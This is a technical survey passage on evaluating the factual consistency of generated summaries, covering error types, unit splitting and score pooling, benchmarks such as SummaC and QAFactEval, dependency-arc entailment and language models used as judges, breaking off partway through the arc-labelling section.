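# Factual consistency evaluation for summaries and other generated text: scoring small units and combining the scores

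## What it means for a generated text to agree with its source

A generated text, or output, is factually consistent with its source when the source supports every statement in it. The source is the document or sentence that the output has to agree with. The output is usually a summary, but it can also be a paraphrase or an answer to a question. Researchers also call this property faithfulness, and they often describe a consistent output as one that its source entails, meaning that if the source is true, the output is true too.

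Much of the research concerns abstractive summarisers, which write new sentences, rather than extractive ones, which select a document's most important sentences and join them together. An abstractive summariser can make errors when it rewords the source, merges facts from distant paragraphs or draws inferences. These errors are easy to miss because the prose stays fluent and on topic.

### Why fluent summaries contain unsupported statements

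*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) attributes unfaithful summaries partly to training. Most summarisers at the time were trained to give high probability to each successive word of a human-written reference summary, given the document. That objective does not directly reward agreement with the document, and if the reference contains facts that the document lacks, the model learns to add facts.

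How often references do so depends on the data. Two collections of news articles matter most here, because all six test sets in the *SUMMAC* benchmark (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) contain summaries of articles from one or both. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) introduced CNN/DailyMail as a summarisation corpus by joining the bullet points that accompany each story on the two news sites. The resulting summaries are three or four sentences long and stay fairly close to the story's wording. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the second collection, XSum, from 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. XSum is much more abstractive. About 83% of the two-word sequences in its summaries do not occur in the article, against about 54% for CNN and the Daily Mail.

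An XSum summary is the article's own opening sentence, which the dataset's makers separated from the body. A journalist who puts a name or a date in the opening need not repeat it further down, so the summary can easily contain something that the remaining text does not. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported words in summaries of 500 XSum articles. For the four systems they tested, 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three marked, as did 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences.

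Those systems are long obsolete, and *HalluLens* (2025) describes ordinary summarisation tests as less challenging for many advanced models, but the problem persists. Vectara, a company that sells an automatic detector of unsupported content, moved its public ranking of models to longer and harder articles around the release of Gemini 3 Pro. The detector flagged more than 10% of the summaries of these articles from several then-leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) examined the generated answers at the top of Google's search results in spring 2026. They split the answers into 98,020 atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and compared each claim with the pages its answer cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all claims, and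 the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%, though some of these may be due to incomplete retrieval.

### Agreement with the source and truth in the world

Consistency with a source is different from truth. Suppose a news item reads, "The council closed the old bridge on Tuesday after engineers found cracks in two piers," but the reporter got the day wrong and the council closed it on Monday. A summary that gives Tuesday is consistent with the item even though it is false. A summary that gives the correct day, Monday, is inconsistent with the item.

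The second kind of case matters when the reader needs to know what the document contains, right or wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that extracts information from clinical notes, which should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. The paper also tests models on 940 pairs of documents, identical except for one central claim, which agreed with what the models treat as true in one version and opposed it in the other. All 22 model versions tested were less often faithful when summarizing the opposing document, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when simply asked for a summary. Some summaries reversed the claim with no sign that anything had changed. On documents about safety-related topics, one version of the open model Tulu 3 did so 46.9% of the time. A consistency checker should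 count such a reversal as an error, although a checker that measured truth would often reward it.

Researchers disagree about which information a summary may add beyond its source. Maynez and colleagues accept additions from background knowledge if they are factual and improve the summary. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with human labels, has a separate "benign" label for such additions, but annotators often disagreed about when to use it. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, acknowledge that factual consistency is poorly defined in borderline cases, since each dataset's annotators decide for themselves whether inferences and world knowledge count as support. They add that the models of 2021 rarely produced such cases.

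Laban and colleagues take the strict view that any unsupported addition makes a summary inconsistent, even if the addition is true. They do so partly for a practical reason, which is that over 90% of the additions in the XSum study were wrong. That figure describes the summarisers of 2020, so it is a weaker argument for models with far more factual knowledge. The better reason is that the strict view lets a method judge an output from the source alone.

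### Misreadings and additions

Maynez and colleagues divide unsupported content into two kinds. An intrinsic error misrepresents material that is in the source. "Engineers closed the old bridge on Tuesday" is an intrinsic error, because the engineers appear in the news item but the council closed the bridge. An extrinsic error adds information that is not in the source, as in "The council closed the 90-year-old bridge on Tuesday". The source gives no age for the bridge, though the number may well be correct.

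In the XSum study, extrinsic errors appeared in 63.3% to 71.5% of the systems' summaries and in 73.1% of the journalists' sentences, which suggests that the systems largely learned to make them from their training data. Intrinsic errors appeared in 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' summaries but in only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences, so most of these misreadings originated with the systems.

The mix of intrinsic and extrinsic errors also depends on the dataset. Goyal and Durrett inspected 100 summaries from BART, a strong summariser at the time, trained on XSum, and classed 60% of its errors as extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries they inspected contained any error, and most of these errors were intrinsic, typically caused by compressing or fusing sentences. For example, one summary placed two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital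 after a trip there.

Intrinsic errors are harder to catch by comparing words. Every word of "Engineers closed the old bridge on Tuesday" appears in the source, and only the relation between two of them is wrong. This is a major reason to judge an output in small pieces, and to choose pieces that express relations.

### One error is enough

The strict definition has a simple form once an output is in pieces. Let a unit be any part of the output that a method judges separately, such as a sentence or a claim. Give each of the *n* units a true label *y*, which is 1 if the source supports the unit and 0 if it does not. The true label *Y* of the whole output is then

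$$Y = \min(y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n).$$

Under the conjunctive rule, an output is consistent only if every unit in it is consistent. A summary with nine consistent sentences and one inconsistent one scores 0, the same as a summary with ten inconsistent sentences. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) identifies this rule as the assumption behind many benchmarks.

The central difficulty of unit-based evaluation is that the rule applies to true labels, which no automatic method has. A method has only a unit score for each piece, a number from 0 to 1 that a fallible model assigns, with 1 meaning full support. The lowest unit score is not necessarily the best estimate of *Y*, because one mistakenly low score for a supported unit would give the whole output a low score. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of that mistake, but it reduces the effect of a real error just as much. *Evaluating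 Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) defines an output as non-factual if any of its units lacks support, but averages the unit scores because taking the lowest proved very unstable.

### Split, judge, pool

Unit-based methods share three steps. First, they split the output into units, which may be sentences, atomic claims, questions that the output answers, or dependency arcs (labelled grammatical links between two words, such as a verb and its subject). Second, they score each unit against the source. Third, they pool the unit scores into one score for the output. Mean pooling takes the average of the unit scores, and min pooling takes the lowest.

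A parser, a program that finds grammatical structure, can turn the faulty sentence about the engineers, for example, into arcs, which are links between words. The table shows these arcs with invented scores, but omits the links to "the" and the full stop because they contain very little information about the event.

| Arc in "Engineers closed the old bridge on Tuesday" | In plain words | True label | Unit score |
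|---|---|---|---|
| closed → engineers (subject) | Engineers did the closing | 0 | 0.10 |
| closed → bridge (object) | The thing they closed was a bridge | 1 | 0.98 |
| bridge → old (modifier) | The bridge is old | 1 | 0.96 |
| closed → Tuesday (time) | The closing happened on Tuesday | 1 | 0.96 |

Under the conjunctive rule, the sentence is inconsistent. The judge gave a low score only to the unit that is wrong, so the four scores show where the error is. Pooling them into a single number, such as the mean (0.75) or the minimum (0.10), loses that information.

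A second output for the same source, "The council shut the old bridge on Tuesday", is entirely consistent with it. Suppose the judge mishandles the synonym and gives the arc from "shut" to "bridge" only 0.35, and gives the other arcs 0.95, 0.97 and 0.93. The mean is 0.80 and the minimum is 0.35. Whether the mean or the minimum handles these two sentences well depends on what the user needs the score for.

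### How researchers test a method

Every test needs outputs that people have already labelled, so any failure by the annotators to apply the conjunctive rule affects the test too. Zhang and colleagues present evidence of such failures. The common tests otherwise differ considerably in what they require.

The least demanding test gives a method two outputs for one source, one consistent and one not, and counts how often the consistent one gets the higher score. In 2020 Goyal and Durrett used 373 such pairs, with source sentences from CNN/DailyMail. Guessing gets 50% of pairs right, and people get 83.9%. Only the order within each pair matters, so a method whose scores all lay between 0.90 and 0.91 could still get every pair right. Both ways of pooling rank the two bridge sentences correctly, since 0.80 is above 0.75 and 0.35 is above 0.10.

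ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also depends only on how a method orders outputs, but the ordering covers a whole collection. It summarises how well the method separates consistent outputs from inconsistent ones across all thresholds, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen consistent output scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Those two outputs usually have different sources and lengths, so a method whose scores vary with the kind of document can do well on pairs that share a source but have a poor ROC-AUC.

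Correlation with human labels also requires no threshold. Spearman's coefficient compares only the rank order of scores and labels, while Pearson's also depends on the distances between scores. Maynez and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.431 for an entailment model's score and at most 0.197 for ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Correlation suits graded labels, such as ratings from one to five, but Laban and colleagues consider it an uncommon choice for yes-or-no labels.

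For yes-or-no labels they prefer balanced accuracy, and this measure does need a usable threshold, a score above which the method accepts an output. It is the average of the accuracy on consistent outputs and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here *TP* is the number of consistent outputs that the method accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects (false alarms). *TN* is the number of inconsistent outputs it rejects, and *FP* is the number it accepts. The averaging matters because test sets are lopsided. In one of the benchmark's six test sets, 90.6% of the summaries are consistent, so a method that accepts everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90.6% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

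Laban and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled examples set aside for this. Someone checking summaries of a new kind of document may have no such examples and must fix the threshold in advance. Vectara, for example, counts any summary scoring below 0.5 as containing unsupported content. A threshold of 0.5 fails on the two bridge sentences under both ways of pooling. Both sentences pass with the mean, so the error is missed, and both fail with the minimum, so the correct sentence is wrongly flagged. A threshold of 0.78 for the mean or 0.2 for the minimum would have separated them, but finding those values requires the labels.

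## Scoring whole texts, pairs of sentences and answers to questions

The simplest way to check an output is to judge the whole text at once, without splitting it or pooling scores. By 2020, models for natural language inference (NLI) seemed well suited to this. NLI is the task of reading two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimating how likely it is that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written large collections of labelled examples, such as MNLI, and models trained on them came close to human performance. Document-level entailment takes the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and uses the model's probability of entailment as the score.

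The first results were poor. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) took 503 sentences from summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and paired each with its whole article. On these pairs, a model trained on MNLI had a balanced accuracy of 51.4% and one trained on a fact-checking collection had 52.1%, both barely better than guessing. One likely cause is that a news article runs to dozens of sentences, while NLI examples mostly pair one short sentence with another. In pilot experiments, Laban and colleagues found that NLI models failed on sources of 50 sentences or more.

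### A classifier trained on corrupted sentences

Kryściński and colleagues responded by training a model on whole articles. No labelled dataset of that kind existed, and when they tried to crowdsource one, the annotators agreed too rarely for the labels to be reliable. The researchers therefore wrote rules that produce labelled examples automatically.

The procedure draws a random sentence from an article and uses it as a positive example, since the article supports it by definition. Translating the sentence into another language and back gives a paraphrase, which also counts as positive. To make negative examples, other rules change the sentence by replacing a name or number with another from the same article, swapping one pronoun for another, or adding or removing "not". A last rule randomly repeats or deletes words so that the model learns to tolerate clumsy wording. The procedure produced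 just over a million examples from CNN/DailyMail, about half of them negative. Training BERT, a small language model of the time, on these examples produced FactCC, which labels a sentence as consistent or inconsistent given the full article.

FactCC reached 72.7% on the 503 CNN/DailyMail sentences, about 20 points above the NLI models. On the more abstractive XSum summaries, it scored 54.1%, while the model trained on MNLI scored 59.9%. The training data explains much of this reversal. Every example began as a single sentence from the article, so the data included no supported claims that combined facts from several places. The corruptions were also cruder than many real errors. For example, one rule turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Most of the FactCC mistakes that the researchers inspected involved violations of common sense that no rule had imitated. FactCC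 also failed on highly reworded claims, errors about time, and pronouns or names that pointed to the wrong person.

A second version of the model also highlighted the words it classified as wrong and the relevant passage of the article. With these highlights, annotators took 178 seconds per example instead of 225, and their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was still low, but the results show that pointing out where an error may be helps people check the text.

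### From one judgement to a grid of sentence pairs

Laban and colleagues returned to NLI models but changed their input. In their main example, the source has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which the source does not support. Given the whole source and the whole summary, a competitive NLI model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91. Under the conjunctive rule, the correct score is 0. The other two summary sentences do follow from the source, and a single score for the whole text can easily reflect that overall match.

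Their method, SummaC, instead runs the NLI model on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. With *M* source sentences and *N* summary sentences, this gives an *M* × *N* matrix *E* of entailment probabilities, with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. In the example the matrix has these values:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
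|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", because it needs no training of its own), reduces the matrix to one score in two steps:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i} E_{ij}$$

The first step takes the highest value in each column, because a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the source. Here the maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the 0.04 correctly marks the bad sentence. The second step averages the maxima (mean pooling), which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the bad sentence, the score would be 0.985.

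A score of 0.67 is much better than 0.91 for this summary, but the improvement depends on the summary being short. If the same bad sentence were in a ten-sentence summary and the other nine sentences averaged 0.985, the mean would be 0.89, almost as high as the 0.91 that the NLI model gave the whole text.

Taking the maximum can cause errors in both directions. When a summary sentence combines facts from two source sentences, neither may entail it alone, so its maximum score is low even though the source supports it. An unsupported sentence can also pass because of a single spuriously high score, which is more likely when the source is long.

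The second version, SummaC-Conv, reduces this dependence on a single value by using the whole column. It sorts the column's values into bins of equal width and counts how many fall into each. With five bins, the first summary sentence has the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two of its values lie below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. The unsupported third sentence has 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small learned layer with one weight per bin then turns the counts into a score for the sentence. The real system has 50 bins, and 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples were enough to train it. Like SummaC-ZS, it then averages the scores of the summary's sentences. Laban and colleagues chose the average for SummaC-ZS after also trying the minimum and the maximum.

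### What the 2021 benchmark showed

To compare methods, Laban and colleagues converted six existing collections of labelled summaries to yes-or-no labels and averaged the balanced accuracy over the six. These are the main results as they stood in 2021, with the speed of each method on one graphics processor:

| Method | What it compares | Balanced accuracy | Sources per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
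| Document-level entailment | Whole source and whole summary | 61.3% | 6,200 |
| FactCC | Whole source and summary, after training on corrupted sentences | 62.8% | 13,900 |
| QuestEval | Answers to questions | 69.4% | 23 |
| SummaC-ZS | Sentence pairs, maximum then mean | 72.1% | 435 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentence pairs, histogram then mean | 74.4% | 433 |

The dependency arc method scored 64.2%, between FactCC and QuestEval. FactCC's score varied a good deal with the data, from 75.9% on the test set its makers labelled to between 57.6% and 63.1% on the other five. SummaC-Conv's ranged from 89.5% on FactCC's test set to 62.7% on the Polytope dataset, where QuestEval did better with 70.3%. An average over six datasets is therefore a weak guide to how a method will do on a new kind of text.

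SummaC split the texts and also used a better NLI model than the document-level baseline, so its lead of more than ten points in the table may not be due to splitting alone. Its model was trained on MNLI and also on VitaminC, a collection of closely related texts that differ in whether they support a claim. Laban and colleagues separated the two effects in a further experiment that varied how finely they cut the source and the summary. Selected results follow, in balanced accuracy.

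| Unit of the source | Unit of the summary | MNLI only, SummaC-ZS | MNLI and VitaminC, SummaC-ZS | MNLI and VitaminC, SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% | – |
| Whole text | Sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% | – |
| Sentence | Whole text | 58.7% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

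With the model trained only on MNLI, splitting both texts into sentences raised accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With the better model, SummaC-ZS scored 72.1% with or without splitting, and only the learned histogram improved accuracy, by about two points. Splitting thus mainly helped NLI models that performed poorly on long inputs, and training on subtler examples also reduced that problem.

Kryściński and colleagues had argued that checking one sentence against another is not enough, because a claim can depend on several parts of the source. With the better model, SummaC-ZS did best when the source stayed whole and only the summary was split. This fits their argument, but a lead of one point is too small to prove it. With the same model, it did worst when the source was split and the summary stayed whole, which is unsurprising because a single source sentence rarely supports an entire summary.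 Laban and colleagues recommended splitting both the source and the summary into sentences.

### Asking questions about the output

A sentence can hold several facts, and a sentence score does not show which of them is wrong. Question-based metrics use a smaller unit, a question with a short answer. In QAGS, a basic example that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, one model generates questions from the output. Another answers each question twice, once from the output and once from the source. The metric measures how similar the two answers are and averages the similarity over all questions.

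The faulty sentence from the bridge example, "Engineers closed the old bridge on Tuesday", might lead to three questions:

- Who closed the old bridge on Tuesday? The output's answer is "engineers" and the source's is "the council".
- What did engineers close on Tuesday? Both texts give "the old bridge".
- When did engineers close the old bridge? Both give "Tuesday".

If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the average is 0.67. The first question reveals the error. The other two contain the error in their wording, and a model that only looks for the most likely answer will miss it.

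QuestEval (2021) generates questions from both the summary and the source, tries to answer each set from the other text, and combines the results into one score. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, object that this confuses consistency with relevance. If a summary leaves out a detail of the source, a question about that detail can't be answered from the summary, so the summary loses points even if it contains nothing false.

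Their own metric, QAFactEval, works as follows:

1. It picks out the short noun phrases in the summary, such as "engineers" or "the old bridge", as answers to ask about.
2. A language model writes a question for each answer, using the summary as context.
3. A question-answering model tries each question on the summary itself. If it finds no answer there, the question is badly formed and the metric drops it.
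4. The same model decides whether the source answers the question. If the source does not, the question scores 0.
5. For the remaining questions, the model takes an answer from the source, and a trained scorer rates how well that answer matches the original phrase.
6. The metric averages the scores of all questions that survived the third step.

The fourth step matters most for sentences like the one about the engineers. A good model should mark "What did engineers close on Tuesday?" as unanswerable, because in the source they closed nothing. When Fabbri and colleagues removed this penalty for unanswerable questions, balanced accuracy on their validation data fell from 77.5% to 72.1%. They explain that in an intrinsic error the chosen phrase often occurs in the source too, but in a different context. Without the penalty, the answering model returns that phrase as its best guess, and the comparison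 counts it as a match.

How the questions were chosen and written made an even larger difference. Asking only about named entities, such as people and places, lowered accuracy to 66.4%, partly because a summary contained only about three of them on average. Using a weaker question-generation model lowered it to 67.0%, whereas replacing the answering model with any of four others lowered it by at most 1.8 points.

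On the test sets, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, against 68.2% for QuestEval and 74.3% for SummaC-Conv. These figures do not exactly match the earlier table because Fabbri and colleagues changed some of Polytope's labels, counting summaries as consistent if their only fault was an omission or an unnecessary addition. A combination of QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv, tuned on labelled examples, scored 79.5%, so the two methods evidently catch partly different errors.

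Some errors are still hard to detect by asking questions. QAFactEval asks only questions whose answers are noun phrases, so a wrong verb, a missing "not" or a "may" that has become "will" is never the answer to a question. Such an error can appear in the wording of a question, but then detecting it depends entirely on the check of whether the source can answer that question. This check also flags some correct statements as errors. In one example, the source reports that the rock group Twisted Sister will play two shows in honour of its late drummer, and the summary states that "the band will perform two shows". The model judged the question "Who will perform two shows?" unanswerable from the source, so the correct statement scored 0.

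### Language models as judges of the whole text

Large language models have made it attractive again to judge the whole output at once. A user puts the source and the output into a prompt and asks whether the source supports the output. This requires no special training, and no threshold if the model answers yes or no.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open language models as judges on the SummaC benchmark. Averaged over single runs, Llama 3.1 70B scored 59.1%, below the document-level entailment method of 2021. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.8%, and Qwen3-32B scored 79.4%, five points above SummaC-Conv. A capable judge can therefore do without the grid of sentence pairs, though Llama's low score shows that a large model is not always a capable judge.

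Scores on *FaithBench* rose even more steeply. This collection is difficult by design because it favours summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. In 2024 every detector tested on it was near 50%, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 56.3%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high, both using FaithJudge. This prompting method gives the judge examples of errors that people have marked. Since GPT-4o appears in both studies, much of the gain must come from the prompt, but marked examples may not be available for a new kind of document.

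The most recent figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets. Each item has a source, a claim and a human label for whether the source supports the claim (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading published systems as of 15 November 2026. The top five have average balanced accuracies between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are "decision models", a type of model released in 2026 that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and generates no text. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells the GauntletScore system, which combines three models and scored 79.5%. That score is uncertain by about two points, so the order of the leading systems means little.

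An average near 80% combines results from very different datasets. The leading systems score around 89% on one set of long answers to questions and around 60% on ExpertQA, which is hard for every system. Judges appear to do much better on a task with clearer answers. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels for factual consistency 90.8% of the time. The annotators agreed with their own majority only slightly more often, 91.8% of the time, and the study describes this task as largely saturated for the strongest judges. However, those labels concern individual facts, and a judge that handles single facts well may still overlook one among many.

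Hobbs and Hinson provide some evidence of this. In one part of LLM-AggreFact, each claim is a complete, multi-sentence summary of a news article, and 57 of the 558 summaries are inconsistent. One of their decision models, which evaluated each summary as a whole, accepted 97.4% of the consistent summaries but caught only 21 of the 57 inconsistent ones. GauntletScore, which breaks the summary into parts, caught 33. It was right in 15 cases where the decision model was wrong. According to an analysis by AI agents that no person checked, eight of those gains came from evaluating the summary one sentence at a time and isolating a single wrong detail. The same problem appeared in the 0.91 example five years earlier, with a far weaker model.

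The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because GauntletScore also uses two other models. One of these, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 75.0% on a sample of the same summaries when given each one whole, against 77.1% for the complete system. With so few inconsistent summaries, this two-point gap could be due to chance. As in the granularity experiment, the best model seems to gain least from splitting the text.

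Judges with similar average accuracy can also differ in the mistakes they tend to make. On a sample from all 11 datasets, the same decision model accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the frontier model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. The frontier model would be the better choice for screening medical summaries, but an editor who wants fewer false alarms might prefer the decision model.

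### How stable the verdicts are

A judge's answer can vary between runs on the same texts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of their judges three times on the same summaries with the same prompt, and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is a common standard for good agreement. Llama 3.1 reached 0.33, DeepSeek-R1 0.63 and Qwen3 0.79. A majority vote over the three runs improved every judge and brought Qwen3 to 80.6%. Switching off random sampling makes the answers repeatable, but it left all three judges slightly less accurate than the average of their single runs with sampling.

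The wording of the prompt is a second source of variation. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each judging prompt and gave them to five models with almost all randomness switched off. Human readers largely agreed that the versions meant the same thing. One task, close to factual consistency, was to rate from 1 to 5 how well an answer follows from its evidence. The ratings from the five wordings had an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Repeating one prompt unchanged gave 0.89 across their tests, and people working from the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

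That made it the most stable of the tasks they tried. Judgements agreed far less on how interesting or understandable a reply was. When a judge ranked four models by summary quality, changing the wording altered 40% of the positions and sometimes changed the top model. Quality there included coherence and fluency, so the result is not specific to consistency. Still, a claim that one summariser is more faithful than another is safer if it holds under several wordings.

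A third problem arises when a model judges its own work, because language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate summaries written by people and by the same five models, then discarded each model's ratings of its own summaries. In the remaining ratings, the models scored the human summaries higher for faithfulness, as did human annotators. Including the self-ratings reversed some of the comparisons between human and model summaries.

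### Long outputs and rare errors

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added more and more errors to correct answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. Scores from language models that judged the answer directly reflected the added errors less reliably than scores from methods that explicitly split the answer and classify the pieces. A judge that is good at deciding whether a text contains an error may therefore be poor at measuring how many it contains.

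Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, tested 11 systems on four collections of summaries of long documents, such as government reports and scientific papers. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini, which judged each summary sentence against the source. A summary's score was the share of its sentences that the model accepted.

The threshold was again a problem. On the collection with government reports, GPT-4o had a ROC-AUC of 82.5%, so its scores ordered the summaries fairly well, but its balanced accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 was only 53.2%. The labels followed the conjunctive rule, under which one inconsistent sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent. A threshold of 0.5 on an average score, however, rejects a summary only when about half of its sentences fail, and the government report summaries averaged 15 sentences.

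False alarms were the other main difficulty. In a collection of 5,299 summary sentences, human annotators had marked 392 as inconsistent. Zhong and Litman examined three detectors in detail, including one that prompts a language model to reason about each sentence. Each detector flagged more than 900 sentences, and over three quarters of the flagged sentences were consistent. Because errors are rare, even a modest false alarm rate among consistent sentences can produce more false alarms than there are real errors.

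The correlation with human scores also depended on the quality of the summaries. For GPT-4o, it was 0.54 on summaries by older systems such as BART, 0.43 on those by open language models, and 0.02 on those by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Gemini's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.14, and no other system had a significant correlation on that last group. Part of the decline is statistical, because when nearly every sentence is right, the human scores vary too little for other scores to correlate with them strongly. The remaining errors were also subtler. For example, nine of the 11 systems missed the error in a summary that called a character a space pirate when he was a hunter of space pirates.

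## Dependency arcs as the unit: how the 2020 model judges them

A dependency arc is close to the smallest unit that still expresses a relation, whereas a sentence or question can combine several facts. Dependency arc entailment (DAE), which Goyal and Durrett introduced in 2020, scores each arc of the output separately. They objected that the sentence-level entailment models of the time were trained on examples unlike the errors that text generators make, and that a single score per sentence did not show which part was wrong.

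### When a source supports an arc

Each arc runs from a head word to a child word. In "The council closed the old bridge on Tuesday", one arc runs from "closed" to "council" with the label "subject". The source entails an arc if it entails the relation that the arc implies between its two words. In this example, the relation is that the council did the closing.

Judging arcs separately can distinguish correct and incorrect parts of the same phrase. In 2021, Goyal and Durrett discussed a faulty summary in which someone arrested "seven games". The arc from "arrested" to "games" is unsupported because nobody arrested any games, but the arc from "games" to "seven" is supported because there were seven games.

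The source and the output can word the same event differently, so Goyal and Durrett assume that the events and people in the output correspond to those in the source unless there is direct evidence against it. If the source reports a "military takeover" and the output a "military coup", the two count as the same event, and the arc from "coup" to "military" is supported.

DAE has only two labels, entailed and non-entailed, so it combines the neutral and contradicted cases that NLI separates. An invented age for the bridge is neutral and a wrong date for its closure is a contradiction, but either one makes a summary inconsistent. With one label for both, a low score does not distinguish an invented detail from a misread one.

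If the source entails a whole sentence, it also entails every arc in it. But the source can entail every arc in a sentence without entailing the whole sentence, and many of the errors DAE misses are in sentences like this.

Not every arc gets a score. Goyal and Durrett leave out eight types that they consider only weakly tied to meaning:

| Label | What the arc attaches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| punct | Punctuation | The full stop |
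| det | A determiner | "the", "every" |
| case | A preposition | "on" |
| aux | An auxiliary verb | "will", "has" |
| auxpass | The auxiliary of a passive verb | "was" in "was closed" |
| cop | A form of "to be" before a description | "is" in "is old" |
| mark | A word that introduces a clause | "that", "if" |
| dep | A word whose relation the parser could not classify | – |

Leaving out prepositions does little harm because the method uses "enhanced" dependencies, which include the preposition in the label of the main arc. For example, the arc from "closed" to "Tuesday" has a different label in "on Tuesday" than in "before Tuesday". Leaving out "will" and "every" is more serious.

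Goyal and Durrett chose grammatical dependencies over a richer description of meaning because existing parsers were very accurate and the method then needs no second model to write questions. A parser can also find arcs in an unfinished sentence, so a generator could in principle check each relation as it writes.

### From two texts to a score for each arc

Let *x* be the source, *h* the output and *d*(*h*) the set of arcs in the output. The model joins *x* and *h* into one sequence and passes it through an encoder *E*, a pretrained language model that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers. Each vector depends on the entire sequence, so the vector for "closed" in the output reflects both the words around it and what the source contains about closing.

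For an arc *a* with head word *a<sub>h</sub>*, child word *a<sub>c</sub>* and label *a<sub>d</sub>*, the model builds this representation:

$$\mathbf{r}_a = [E(x;h)_{a_h};\; E(x;h)_{a_c};\; E(a_d)]$$

The outer semicolons mean that the three vectors stand end to end. The first two come from the joint reading of source and output, while the encoder processes the label alone, without context. Each vector has 768 numbers, so the arc's representation has 2,304. (The 2021 version of the model drops the label vector and keeps the other two.)

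A linear layer, a matrix *W* of learned weights, reduces these numbers to two, one for each label. The softmax function then converts the pair into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y \mid a; x) = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{r}_a)$$

For example, if the layer produces 2 for "entailed" and −1 for "non-entailed", the probability of "entailed" is e² / (e² + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.95. That probability is the arc's unit score, and DAE averages the unit scores to get the sentence's score.

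During training, the loss for each arc is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. In the example, the loss is about 0.05 if the arc is supported and about 3 if it is not, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. An arc with no label adds nothing to the loss. This allowed Goyal and Durrett to train on sentences with only some arcs labeled, as their labeling method required.

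The 2020 model was tried with two encoders, BERT and ELECTRA, each with 110 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. The input held at most 128 tokens, enough for a pair of sentences but not for a news article, so the model is in effect a tool for comparing one sentence with another.

### Labels without annotators

Goyal and Durrett saw three obstacles to having people label the arcs. Entailment is often a matter of degree, and an arc may have no right answer when its context changes. Annotators would also have to understand the grammatical labels and judge each relation apart from the rest of its sentence.

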